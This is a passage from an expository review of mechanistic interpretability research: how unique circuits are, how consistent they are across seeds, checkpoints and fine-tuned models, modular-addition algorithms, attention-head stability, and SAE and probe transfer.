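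One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose two neurons feed the output of a small network that computes XOR. For the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the first neuron has activations 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the second has 0, 1, 1 and 3. The output is three times the first minus twice the second, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0. If we count a neuron as on when its activation is above 0, either neuron acts as an OR gate. If we raise the threshold to 1, either acts as an AND gate. Since XOR means "OR but not AND", we can call the first neuron OR and the second AND, or the other way round, and both interpretations fit all four inputs.

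The alternative strategy is to propose an algorithm and then locate it in the network with interchange interventions, which is a stricter test. In the example, copying the first neuron's activation from (1,1) into a run on (0,0) makes the output 6, which we count as 1. That is correct if the first neuron computes OR, because OR is now 1 and AND is still 0. If the first neuron computed AND, the output should have been 0, so the intervention rules out that reading.

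The stricter test still did not give a unique answer for the real network. Méloux and colleagues proposed two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under every intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. They kept only minimal matches, so the count doesn't include larger versions of the same match. The 85 circuits were not filtered this way, and some may differ only in edges that have no effect.

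The two strategies fail for different reasons. Matching the output doesn't determine which subnetwork is "the" circuit if the network contains redundant routes, and a circuit's activations don't determine which values count as 0 and which as 1. Starting from an algorithm doesn't completely avoid either problem, and a perfect match doesn't rule out algorithms that nobody tried. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 ways to build XOR from AND, OR and NOT within three levels of gates.

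The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 explanations under the circuit-first strategy and 8 under the algorithm-first strategy. With five neurons, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. These figures exclude networks where the search found no valid explanation. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on similar networks, reports that wider hidden layers produced many more equivalent circuits, and that training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly linked to uniqueness.

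These are toy networks, and nobody can run the same enumeration on a language model. But Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

Méloux and colleagues also raise the possibility that several explanations of one model may be acceptable if each helps us predict or control it. But non-uniqueness is a serious problem for comparing models. If researchers pick one of the 85 XOR circuits from each of two exact copies of the network, they will probably pick different ones and could conclude that the copies work differently.

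### What different edges imply about function

One response is to test whether circuits can perform each other's function instead of comparing their edges. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control condition. Three extractions per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

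The circuits' edges differed between bands and between repeated extractions within a band. But the edges that seemed specific to one band also helped in the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between bands also worked, which suggests that the internal representations were the same.

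Tests that miss real differences could produce a result like this. To check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a token after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components, and the tests being checked detected a difference in both edges and function. The tests could still miss very small differences, or differences inside a component. They also depend on keeping only the selected edges. Many studies instead keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections. Doing so raised the measured accuracy of these circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

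Mahale reached the opposite conclusion about the IOI circuits, that they are not functionally interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but this is almost exactly the agreement expected from their accuracies alone. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Makou and colleagues used one extraction method and changed the prompts, while Mahale combined circuits from many methods. Mahale's smallest circuits were right on only about 51% of examples, roughly the rate from guessing between the two names, so low agreement between them isn't evidence of two working mechanisms. But kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the larger, more accurate circuits, so poor performance doesn't explain the whole result.

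Circuits with similar edges can also differ in function. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared circuits across 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as IOI with two or three people. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did. The median edge overlaps for these groups were 0.54, 0.55 and 0.45, so overlap only weakly predicted whether a circuit would transfer.

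The same paper found that a single faithful circuit can contain more than one mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition, where 1 matches the full model, but −0.17 on recalling which object is in which box. A circuit extracted from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. About 70% of its edges came from only one of the two separate circuits. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily mistake it for one mechanism.

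How much a circuit varies also depends on the level of detail. When Li and Subramani built circuits from whole components (heads and MLPs), the components that appeared for at least half of the prompts made up a median of 88.6% of an individual prompt's circuit. For circuits of single neurons, the figure was 3.9%. But the stable component circuits were not specific to their tasks. Under EAP-IG, removing a task's own component circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, compared with 29.4 points for neuron circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks' component circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. A high overlap between two models at this level could therefore come from components that they use for almost everything, so a comparison also needs circuits for unrelated tasks as a baseline.

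In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found that a rule for breaking ties had created some of the apparent agreement between two models. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, and compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. When they compared groups of connections, the overlap was low, sometimes close to a random baseline. It was much higher when they compared the ten top-scoring heads in each model. But many heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule chose among them. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random instead, the overlap fell sharply.

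### Certified Circuits

Better procedures can reduce some of this instability. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar idea into a formal guarantee. The method deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p$, runs an existing discovery method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if the discovery method selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs. If the discovery method neither selects nor rejects it that often, the procedure abstains and leaves it out.

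We can see where the guarantee comes from by imagining that someone edits $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove all of them, and the discovery method then sees the same data as before. The edits can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most $1 - p^r$. A share above $\tau$ will stay above one half if $\tau - (1 - p^r) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$, which gives the number of edits that the guarantee covers:

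$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With the default settings for image models, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the fraction is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one added, removed or replaced example. Larger datasets allow more deletion, and Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 edits.

The formula supports a weaker claim than their theorem, which is that the decision about a certified component will not change within this limit. Suppose a discovery method selects an edge whenever at least one of six particular prompts survives deletion. The edge's share is $1 - 0.6^6$, or 0.953, which passes the 0.95 threshold, so the edge enters the circuit. If we replace one of the six with a prompt that lacks this effect, the share falls to $1 - 0.6^5$, or 0.922. The edge still wins a majority but misses the threshold, so this single edit changes the decision from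 inclusion to abstention.

The experiments suggest the method is still useful. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the best certified circuit used 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG, and both reached 100% accuracy. On ImageNet photographs, certified circuits used about half as many neurons as ordinary ones and raised accuracy from 83% to 95%. Certified circuits also tended to overlap more when Anani and colleagues extracted them again from different kinds of images.

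The image accuracies can be misleading because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, certified circuits scored 94% while the full model scored 7%, so the circuits were not reproducing the model's behaviour on those pictures.

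The guarantee covers small edits to the examples when the model, discovery method and settings stay fixed. It does not cover a change of model, metric or ablation, or a switch from EAP-IG to relevance patching. It also doesn't rule out other circuits that work equally well, since a procedure can be stable because it always selects the same one of several.

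## Computations that differ between seeds

Two models can still differ after researchers have aligned their labels and measured their circuits exactly. The best-understood examples come from modular addition, which wraps round at a fixed number $p$, as hours do on a clock. With $p = 7$, 3 + 5 gives 1. A network for this task takes the numbers $a$ and $b$ as tokens and outputs a logit for every possible answer $c$. These networks often "grok", meaning they memorise the training examples early and only much later start to answer unseen ones correctly.

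### Adding with sines and cosines

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds modulo $p$, and other researchers found similar solutions in simpler networks. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises the computation. The network settles on a whole number $k$, called a frequency, and uses it to place each input on a circle. With $\theta = 2\pi k/p$, the number $a$ maps to the point $(\cos\theta a, \sin\theta a)$. Adding $p$ to $a$ moves the point around the circle $k$ times and back to where it started, so numbers that are equal modulo $p$ share a point.

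To add two numbers, the network has to add their angles, which it can do with products of the coordinates:

$$\cos\theta(a+b) = \cos\theta a\cos\theta b - \sin\theta a\sin\theta b$$
$$\sin\theta(a+b) = \sin\theta a\cos\theta b + \cos\theta a\sin\theta b$$

It then scores each candidate answer $c$ by how close its angle is to the total:

$$\cos\theta(a+b)\cos\theta c + \sin\theta(a+b)\sin\theta c = \cos\theta(a+b-c)$$

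If $p$ is prime, this score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer, but the margin can be tiny. With $p = 59$, the runners-up score 0.994. Networks therefore add the scores from several frequencies. Each frequency has different runners-up, so only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

### Two seeds with different frequencies

Suppose $p = 7$, seed A has learned frequencies 1 and 2, and seed B has learned 1 and 3. For 3 + 5, they produce these scores:

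| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |
| Seed B | −0.28 | 2.00 | −0.28 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −1.12 | 0.40 |

Both networks output 1 by the same margin, using the same trigonometric identity, so their algorithms are the same if we describe them as "add angles at a few frequencies". But a more specific finding about A may be false of B. Removing frequency 2 cuts A's margin from 1.60 to 0.38 but doesn't change B's, because B doesn't use that frequency.

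We can turn A into B by renaming the numbers, multiplying every input and output by 3. Frequencies 1 and 2 become 3 and 6, and 6 gives the same cosines as 1 when $p = 7$. This renaming is a symmetry of the task, because $3a + 3b = 3(a+b)$, but not of the network, because it changes the scores of the wrong answers.

Renaming the inputs helps less when $p$ is larger. When $p = 59$, there are 29 distinct frequencies and 118,755 ways to choose five of them. Counting two sets as the same when a renaming turns one into the other still leaves 4,095 sets. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares single neurons instead. It renames the inputs separately for each neuron so that the neuron's frequency becomes 1, after which neurons from different architectures look much alike. But if a network uses several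 frequencies, no single renaming can turn them all into 1.

Their work also suggests why seeds choose differently. If a network picks $m$ frequencies at random, the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, whenever

$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $p = 59$, five randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of giving a margin above 0.5, where the right answer scores 5. Most sets of five frequencies therefore work, so the initial weights can determine which ones a network uses. The choice isn't always arbitrary, since networks trained with a modulus of 66 tended to use frequencies that share a factor with 66.

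*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes a two-layer network with 1,024 neurons that adds numbers modulo 15. Its neurons spread almost evenly over all the frequencies, so we would not expect two seeds to differ in which frequencies they use. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a trainable embedding or more layers makes networks switch from using every frequency to using a few, but they don't know why.

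### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with an operation that combines any two elements and can always be undone. Chughtai and colleagues also trained networks on other groups, such as permutations, where the operation is to apply one reordering after another. They proposed that a network turns each element $a$ into a matrix $\rho(a)$, multiplies the matrices for $a$ and $b$, and scores each answer by

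$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

This is largest when $c$ is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, $\rho(a)$ is a rotation by $\theta a$, and the trace is $2\cos\theta(a+b-c)$, which is the earlier formula times 2.

A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, called representations, which have the same role as the frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues found that different seeds learned different representations, in an order that seemed arbitrary, so they favoured weak universality. They could describe the whole family of possible circuits, but not predict which ones a given network would learn.

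Others have disputed the description of the family. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues studied permutation networks trained under the same conditions and concluded that they recognise cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a group can be divided. The numbers modulo 6, for example, split into {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. This disagreement is about how to interpret one kind of network, so it is not evidence that seeds compute in different ways.

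McCracken and colleagues tried to reconcile the accounts using the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can identify a number modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to one coset, and only one number lies in both. In their account, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to an "approximate coset", a set of numbers that the frequency places close together on its circle.

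They call this an abstract algorithm and compare it to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement with different data structures. This criterion doesn't depend on which frequencies a network uses or how it combines them, so seeds with different frequencies count as the same. That also makes it too coarse for deciding what to ablate. A network could still fail to meet it, for instance by storing the answers in a lookup table.

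### The clock and the pizza

Zhong and colleagues (2023) argued that even networks built from the same circles can combine them in different ways. They compared transformers that learn their attention weights with transformers whose attention is constant. They reported that the first kind learns the "clock" algorithm, which computes the angle of $a+b$ as described above. Transformers with constant attention learn the "pizza" algorithm, which simply adds the two points:

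$$(\cos\theta a + \cos\theta b,\ \sin\theta a + \sin\theta b) = 2\cos\tfrac{\theta(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\tfrac{\theta(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\theta(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The resulting vector lies along half the total angle, so later neurons have to double that angle. They can do this by taking absolute values, since $|\cos x|$ repeats twice as often as $\cos x$. The final score is roughly $|\cos\frac{\theta(a-b)}{2}|\cos\theta(a+b-c)$. A pizza network's score for the right answer therefore depends on the difference between the inputs, unlike an ideal clock's.

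Zhong and colleagues used this prediction to tell the two apart by measuring how much the right answer's logit varies among inputs with the same difference, as a share of its total variation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* gives their values as 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network.

Checking how well a formula fits the logits is a much weaker test. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that the clock formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial pizza logits, and that the pizza formula explains the same share for clock logits. This figure follows from the pizza formula's extra factor, $|\cos\frac{\theta(a-b)}{2}|$, which has a mean of $2/\pi$ and a mean square of $1/2$. The shared variance is therefore $(2/\pi)^2 / (1/2) = 8/\pi^2$, or about 0.81. A researcher who tried only one formula could easily get a good fit and misidentify the algorithm.

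Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two kinds of transformer use the same algorithm after all. They start from the finding that a first-layer neuron's input is close to $\cos(\theta a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta b + \phi_R)$, where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are constants called phases. If each neuron's two phases are equal, this becomes

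$$(\cos\theta a + \cos\theta b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta a + \sin\theta b)\sin\phi$$

so all the neurons at that frequency read the same two numbers, which are the coordinates of the pizza vector. If the phases are independent, the neurons read four numbers, and the inputs form a torus (the surface of a ring) instead of a disc.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on the clock and pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance among the neurons at one frequency, and the points formed a disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the phases of the two kinds of transformer had very similar distributions, although the small difference was statistically significant. A network that received the two inputs side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus. They include this network in the same family because the disc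 is a linear projection of the torus.

This is good evidence that the two transformers share a first-layer representation, and that the clock's multiplication of coordinates does not happen where Zhong and colleagues placed it. Membership in the broader family is less informative, because the torus is the two input circles side by side, so any network that reads those circles linearly would belong, whatever it did next. A shared first layer is also compatible with later differences, such as the scores of 0.85 and 0.17. Since the transformers differ in architecture, the dispute provides little evidence about whether seeds of one architecture would divide into clocks and pizzas.

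### Truong's chimeras

Truong (2026), in the preprint *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, measured how often one small transformer learns the same frequencies when trained from different seeds. The experiments covered 32 seeds each for addition and multiplication modulo 59. Truong took the power spectrum of each network's token embeddings, which shows how strongly each frequency is present, and compared the spectra by cosine similarity. No pair of seeds reached a similarity of 0.9 on either task, and the average was 0.18 to 0.20.

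This is about what we would expect if each seed led to a random set of frequencies. Two networks that each use five of 29 frequencies, chosen at random and with equal strength, have an average similarity of 5/29, or 0.17. The chance that they use the same five is 1 in 118,755, so an exact match is unlikely among the 496 pairs that 32 seeds form. Truong leaves open whether the positive similarity of every pair reflects some shared structure, but two spectra cannot have a negative similarity because power is never negative.

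The spectrum also doesn't fully identify a circuit. It omits the phases and everything after the embedding, so a clock circuit and a pizza circuit with the same frequencies would look identical. It can also exaggerate differences. Seeds A and B in the earlier example would have a similarity of only 0.5, even though renaming the numbers turns one into the other.

Truong then asked which property of a partly trained network determines its final circuit. A network's weights, listed as one long vector, have a length, or norm, and a direction. Truong took 20 pairs of runs that had not yet grokked, combined the direction of one run (the donor) with the norm of the other (the recipient), and continued training. Each pair was combined both ways, and in all 40 cases the final spectrum was closer to the donor's than to the recipient's. When Truong replaced the donor's direction with a random one at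 the same angle from the recipient's, training led to neither run's spectrum.

The chimera contains almost nothing from run A, because giving B's direction A's norm just multiplies all of B's weights by the same number. The result shows that rescaling rarely changes a run's final frequencies, and that the weights largely determine those frequencies before the network generalises. It doesn't show that a circuit can be moved into a network that already has its own, although Truong describes the experiment as carrying a circuit's identity from one run to another.

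A follow-up experiment mixed the two networks by gradually moving the direction from the recipient's to the donor's while keeping the recipient's norm. The final spectrum changed abruptly. On average, 82% to 88% of the change happened within a single step covering a quarter of the distance. Recipients with a high norm switched to the donor's circuit 24% to 44% of the way along, and those with a low norm switched at 64% to 89%.

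Truong concludes that the recipient's norm governs how easily its circuit can be overwritten. But Truong favoured pairs with very different norms, and low-norm runs tended to be closer to grokking. High-norm recipients would therefore usually have had donors closer to grokking than they were, and that difference, rather than the norm, may explain why their circuits were easier to overwrite.

All these experiments used a one-layer transformer with 128-dimensional embeddings. The two tasks are also closely related, since multiplying the numbers 1 to 58 modulo 59 amounts to adding their discrete logarithms modulo 58. Truong acknowledges that the results may not extend to other architectures or tasks.

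### Circuit size and its threshold

He and colleagues compared seeds by a measure that does not depend on knowing the algorithm. For a set of components $S$, let $\mu_S$ be the share of interchange interventions on $S$ that switch the output to the donor's answer. The circuit size is the number of components in the smallest set that succeeds often enough:

$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\}$$

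They first trained 30 recurrent networks to detect whether a binary sequence contains an odd number of ones. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running state, here of six units. All 30 were 100% accurate. With $\tau = 0.9$, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

Noise cannot explain these differences, because He and colleagues tried all 64 subsets of units in all 512 possible contexts. Rotation is also unlikely to explain them, since the gates in these networks act on each unit separately, as in an MLP. But the size only measures how many units a network spreads the answer across. Three units in one network could hold the same variable as two in another, and later steps could use it in the same way.

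For language models, they tested GPT-2 small and the five retrained seeds on IOI. The success rates below come from 2,048 pairs of prompts, and the sizes for $\tau = 0.98$ follow from them.

| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Size at 0.90 | Size at 0.95 | Size at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
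| Seed 49 | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 343 | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The five seeds differ in number of heads at a threshold of 0.95 but agree at 0.90 and 0.98. Among thresholds above 0.5, only those between about 0.905 and 0.975 separate two-head models from three-head ones, because the best pair of heads succeeds 90.5% of the time in one model and 97.5% in another. That difference is real, but describing it as "two heads or three" makes it sound larger than it is.

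Some of these sizes might also change with new prompts. A success rate of 0.905 from 2,048 prompt pairs has a standard error of about 0.0065, so it is not clearly above 0.90. Within the seed 21 run, the size at 0.95 went from two to three and back to two between training steps 200,000 and 400,000, while accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. The size varied as much within this run as it did between the final seeds. Jumps like these are one reason He and colleagues developed a theory of how much evidence it takes to support a claim about circuit size.

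The gap between GPT-2 small and the other five models is harder to explain by the threshold. Its best pair succeeds only 46.6% of the time, compared with at least 90.5% in every other model. But the seed may not be the cause, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small on different data and the other models scale their attention scores differently.

The three heads in GPT-2 small are all S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8. In each of the five seeds, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads has a success rate above 0.9, and it always combines a head in layer 8 with one in layer 9 or 10. The head indices vary, but the depths are similar enough to suggest a shared arrangement. Testing this would require finding out what each head does, which the success rate alone does not show.

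### Attention heads across many retrainings

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measuring whether individual heads reappear when a model is retrained. They trained 26 configurations of GPT-like models that varied in depth, number of heads, optimiser and whether they had MLPs. They used 50 seeds per configuration for models with two, four or eight layers, and five for models with 12.

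They compared heads by their attention patterns, the weights $A_{ij}$. These patterns refer to positions in the text, so they don't depend on how a model orients its residual stream. For a head $h$ in model $m$, the stability score is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\max_j \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\!\big(A_h^{m}(p),\,A_j^{n}(p)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of seeds and $P$ is a set of 100 prompts. For each other model $n$, the formula averages the similarity over prompts, takes the best-matching head $j$ in the same layer, and then averages those best matches over the models.

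Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, the average score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The dip was larger in deeper models. It was smaller with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, than with plain Adam. AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, but barely changed how well they predicted text. So how a model is trained can affect whether its heads recur across seeds even when it hardly affects performance.

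A possible reason is that AdamW keeps weights small, since layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The evidence for this link is uneven, with correlations ranging from −0.03 to −0.84 across the 8- and 12-layer models. The two-layer models all had correlations of exactly 1 or −1, but these are uninformative because each was calculated from only two points.

Bali and colleagues also ablated each head and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In later layers, ablating the less stable heads tended to hurt prediction more. The correlations were small and noisy, so this is only weak evidence that the most important heads are the hardest to reproduce.

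An attention pattern shows which positions a head attends to, but not what it copies from them or what effect that has. Two heads with opposite effects could therefore get a high score, such as a name mover and a negative name mover, which both attend to names. Heads with the same role could also score low if they pick up the same information from different positions. The formula doesn't require a one-to-one matching, so several heads in one model can have the same best match in another.

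The scores are also hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated heads would score. Attention weights are never negative and each row sums to 1, so even unrelated patterns can look similar. Suppose two heads both put 60% of their attention on the first token, as is common in transformers, and the other 40% on different tokens. Their cosine similarity is at least 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, which is close to the lowest layer average in the eight-layer example. Taking the best of eight or sixteen candidates raises the score further.

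This baseline may partly explain why stability falls sharply as prompts grow from 5 to 50 words. A head that spreads its attention evenly and a head that always attends to the first token have a similarity of 0.68 on five tokens but 0.30 on 50. Longer prompts would therefore lower the score even for heads that have nothing in common.

The baseline probably varies between layers too. Bali and colleagues compared heads within the same model and found that heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours more than heads in the middle layers do. If all the heads in a layer are alike, any of them will have a good match in another model. The mid-layer dip could therefore be partly due to heads being more varied there, rather than less reproducible.

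However, the scores reflect more than baseline similarity. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, the best match for most heads was still at a similar depth, though less consistently in the middle layers. A stronger test would subtract each head's best score against heads that should be unrelated, such as those in distant layers, and check whether the dip remains.

The residual stream scored as more stable across seeds than the attention heads in every architecture, but the two scores came from different measures. Bali and colleagues compared residual streams using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another and ignores rotations. They compared heads using the cosine similarity of attention patterns, which has a different baseline. The residual stream's higher score is therefore not direct evidence that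 it varies less. It may still vary less, since models could plausibly reach similar overall states while distributing computation differently among their heads.

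## What survives across checkpoints, sizes and model families

Besides models retrained from another seed, researchers may want a finding to hold for a later checkpoint of the same run, a fine-tuned version, a larger model or a model of another design. The later checkpoint should be the easiest case, because it is trained from the same weights the researcher studied.

### Later checkpoints of the same run

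*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracks circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. It uses EAP-IG to find circuits for four simple tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), naming a later year than the one in the prompt, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, and matching a verb to its subject.

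The heads in these circuits changed during training. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main "successor" head, meaning that it raised the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11". It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, as head 11.0 began to show more of it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly level.

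Tigges and colleagues worked out Pythia-160m's IOI circuit at the end of training and measured its three steps at earlier checkpoints to find out whether the algorithm had changed too. In the first step, heads that detect repetition send information to the S-inhibition heads. In the second, the S-inhibition heads influence the name movers, and in the third, the name movers and some other heads write to the output. The score for each step is the effect of ablating the heads with the expected role, divided by the effect of ablating everything that could have influenced that step. Once the circuit had formed, the scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles.

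Tigges and colleagues identified the heads afresh at each checkpoint by their behavior, so their result shows only that some heads always had these roles and accounted for much of each step. The scores do not cover the components responsible for the rest of each step, so a change among those could go unnoticed. They also used only 70 IOI prompts.

Later work fits this pattern of stable roles and unstable parts. In one of He and colleagues' retrained GPT-2 models, the number of heads needed to carry the answer rose from two to three late in training, then returned to two. McCann's SAE failed when moved between two checkpoints of one Pythia run, which suggests that directions can change as well. But the earlier checkpoint was at step 3,000, or about 6 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues found that name movers emerge between 2 and 8 billion tokens, so McCann's comparison starts while circuits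 are still forming and may be weak evidence about two checkpoints from late in training.

### Fine-tuned versions

A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so its attention heads keep the same indices and its directions start out the same. Researchers can compare the two models without aligning them first, but they still need to know how much of the difference comes from the fine-tuning method and how much from the randomness of a single run.

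Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured this by repeating each method with different seeds. They ran 500 prompts through Qwen3-1.7B and its fine-tuned versions, and used SAEs trained on the base model to read features at layers 14 and 22. They connected features across the two layers with edges, each weighted by the average product of the two features' strengths. They kept each model's 10,000 heaviest edges and defined the distance between two models as one minus the Jaccard index of those edge sets.

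The three methods tested were supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers; and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

| Method and model | Distance from base model | Distance between reruns |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.057 to 0.062 | 0.034 to 0.038 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.044 to 0.045 | 0.022 to 0.026 |
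| DPO, Qwen3-1.7B, same number of steps as SFT | 0.032 to 0.036 | 0.030 to 0.033 |
| Light GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.034 to 0.039 | 0.035 to 0.039 |

In Qwen, SFT replaced about 300 of the 10,000 edges, while two SFT runs differed from each other in about 185. A researcher who compared the base model with only one fine-tuned run would probably attribute all 300 changes to the training method, although another run would have changed a somewhat different set.

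For DPO and GRPO, the base model was about as far from each run as the runs were from one another. If all these distances are equal, any two runs must share about half of the edges that each changed from the base model. The distances alone can't show whether these shared changes are a real effect of the training method or just edges near the cut-off that change easily. The DPO runs also used a learning rate ten times lower than the SFT runs, which may explain some of the difference between DPO and SFT.

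The number of reruns limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. If fine-tuning changed the edges no more than a rerun does, the base model would effectively be one more run. With four reruns, each of the five models would then be equally likely to be the furthest from the others, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/5, however large the distance. Chen, Le and colleagues later ran SFT 20 times, which lowered the bound to 1/21, and found that every run was further from the base model than any two runs were from each other. They also found that rebuilding a graph on a different type of GPU changed it about as much as changing the seed did, so they withdrew an earlier claim about DPO.

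Even the clear SFT result concerns which features are active together, not how the model computes its answers. At 10,000 edges, corrupting the layer-14 features found only in the SFT graph changed the SFT model's output 12 times as much, on average, as corrupting matched random features. But at two of the three graph sizes, these features mattered less in the SFT model than in the base model, relative to features found only in the base graph. If SFT had created a mechanism, the pattern should be the opposite. Chen, Le and colleagues therefore claim a structural change but do not claim that the mechanism changed.

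Kissane and colleagues found in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024) that SAEs trained on base models worked well on the fine-tuned chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but not on that of Gemma v1 2B. When SAE reconstructions replaced the real activations in the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base-model SAE preserved 98.85% of the model's ability to predict text, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. The base-model SAEs also failed on activations with unusually large norms, such as those at the token that marks the start of a text. These made up less than 1% of activations but led to further errors, so Kissane and colleagues excluded them from much of their analysis.

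Transfer seems to be worse in late layers. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. On the instruction-tuned version, SAEs from the base model worked almost as well as newly trained ones at five of the six layers tested, but not at the deepest. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) also found that representations changed more in deeper layers. After five generations of recursive retraining, an SAE from the original model reconstructed activations poorly. Fine-tuning the SAE largely repaired its reconstructions and the full set of features predicted properties of the text as well as before, but the few most informative features still predicted them less well.

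A linear probe is a simpler tool, a classifier that predicts a property of the input from a weighted sum of a model's activations. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each base model: the developer's chat model, and a reasoning model fine-tuned from the base model on answers from DeepSeek-R1.

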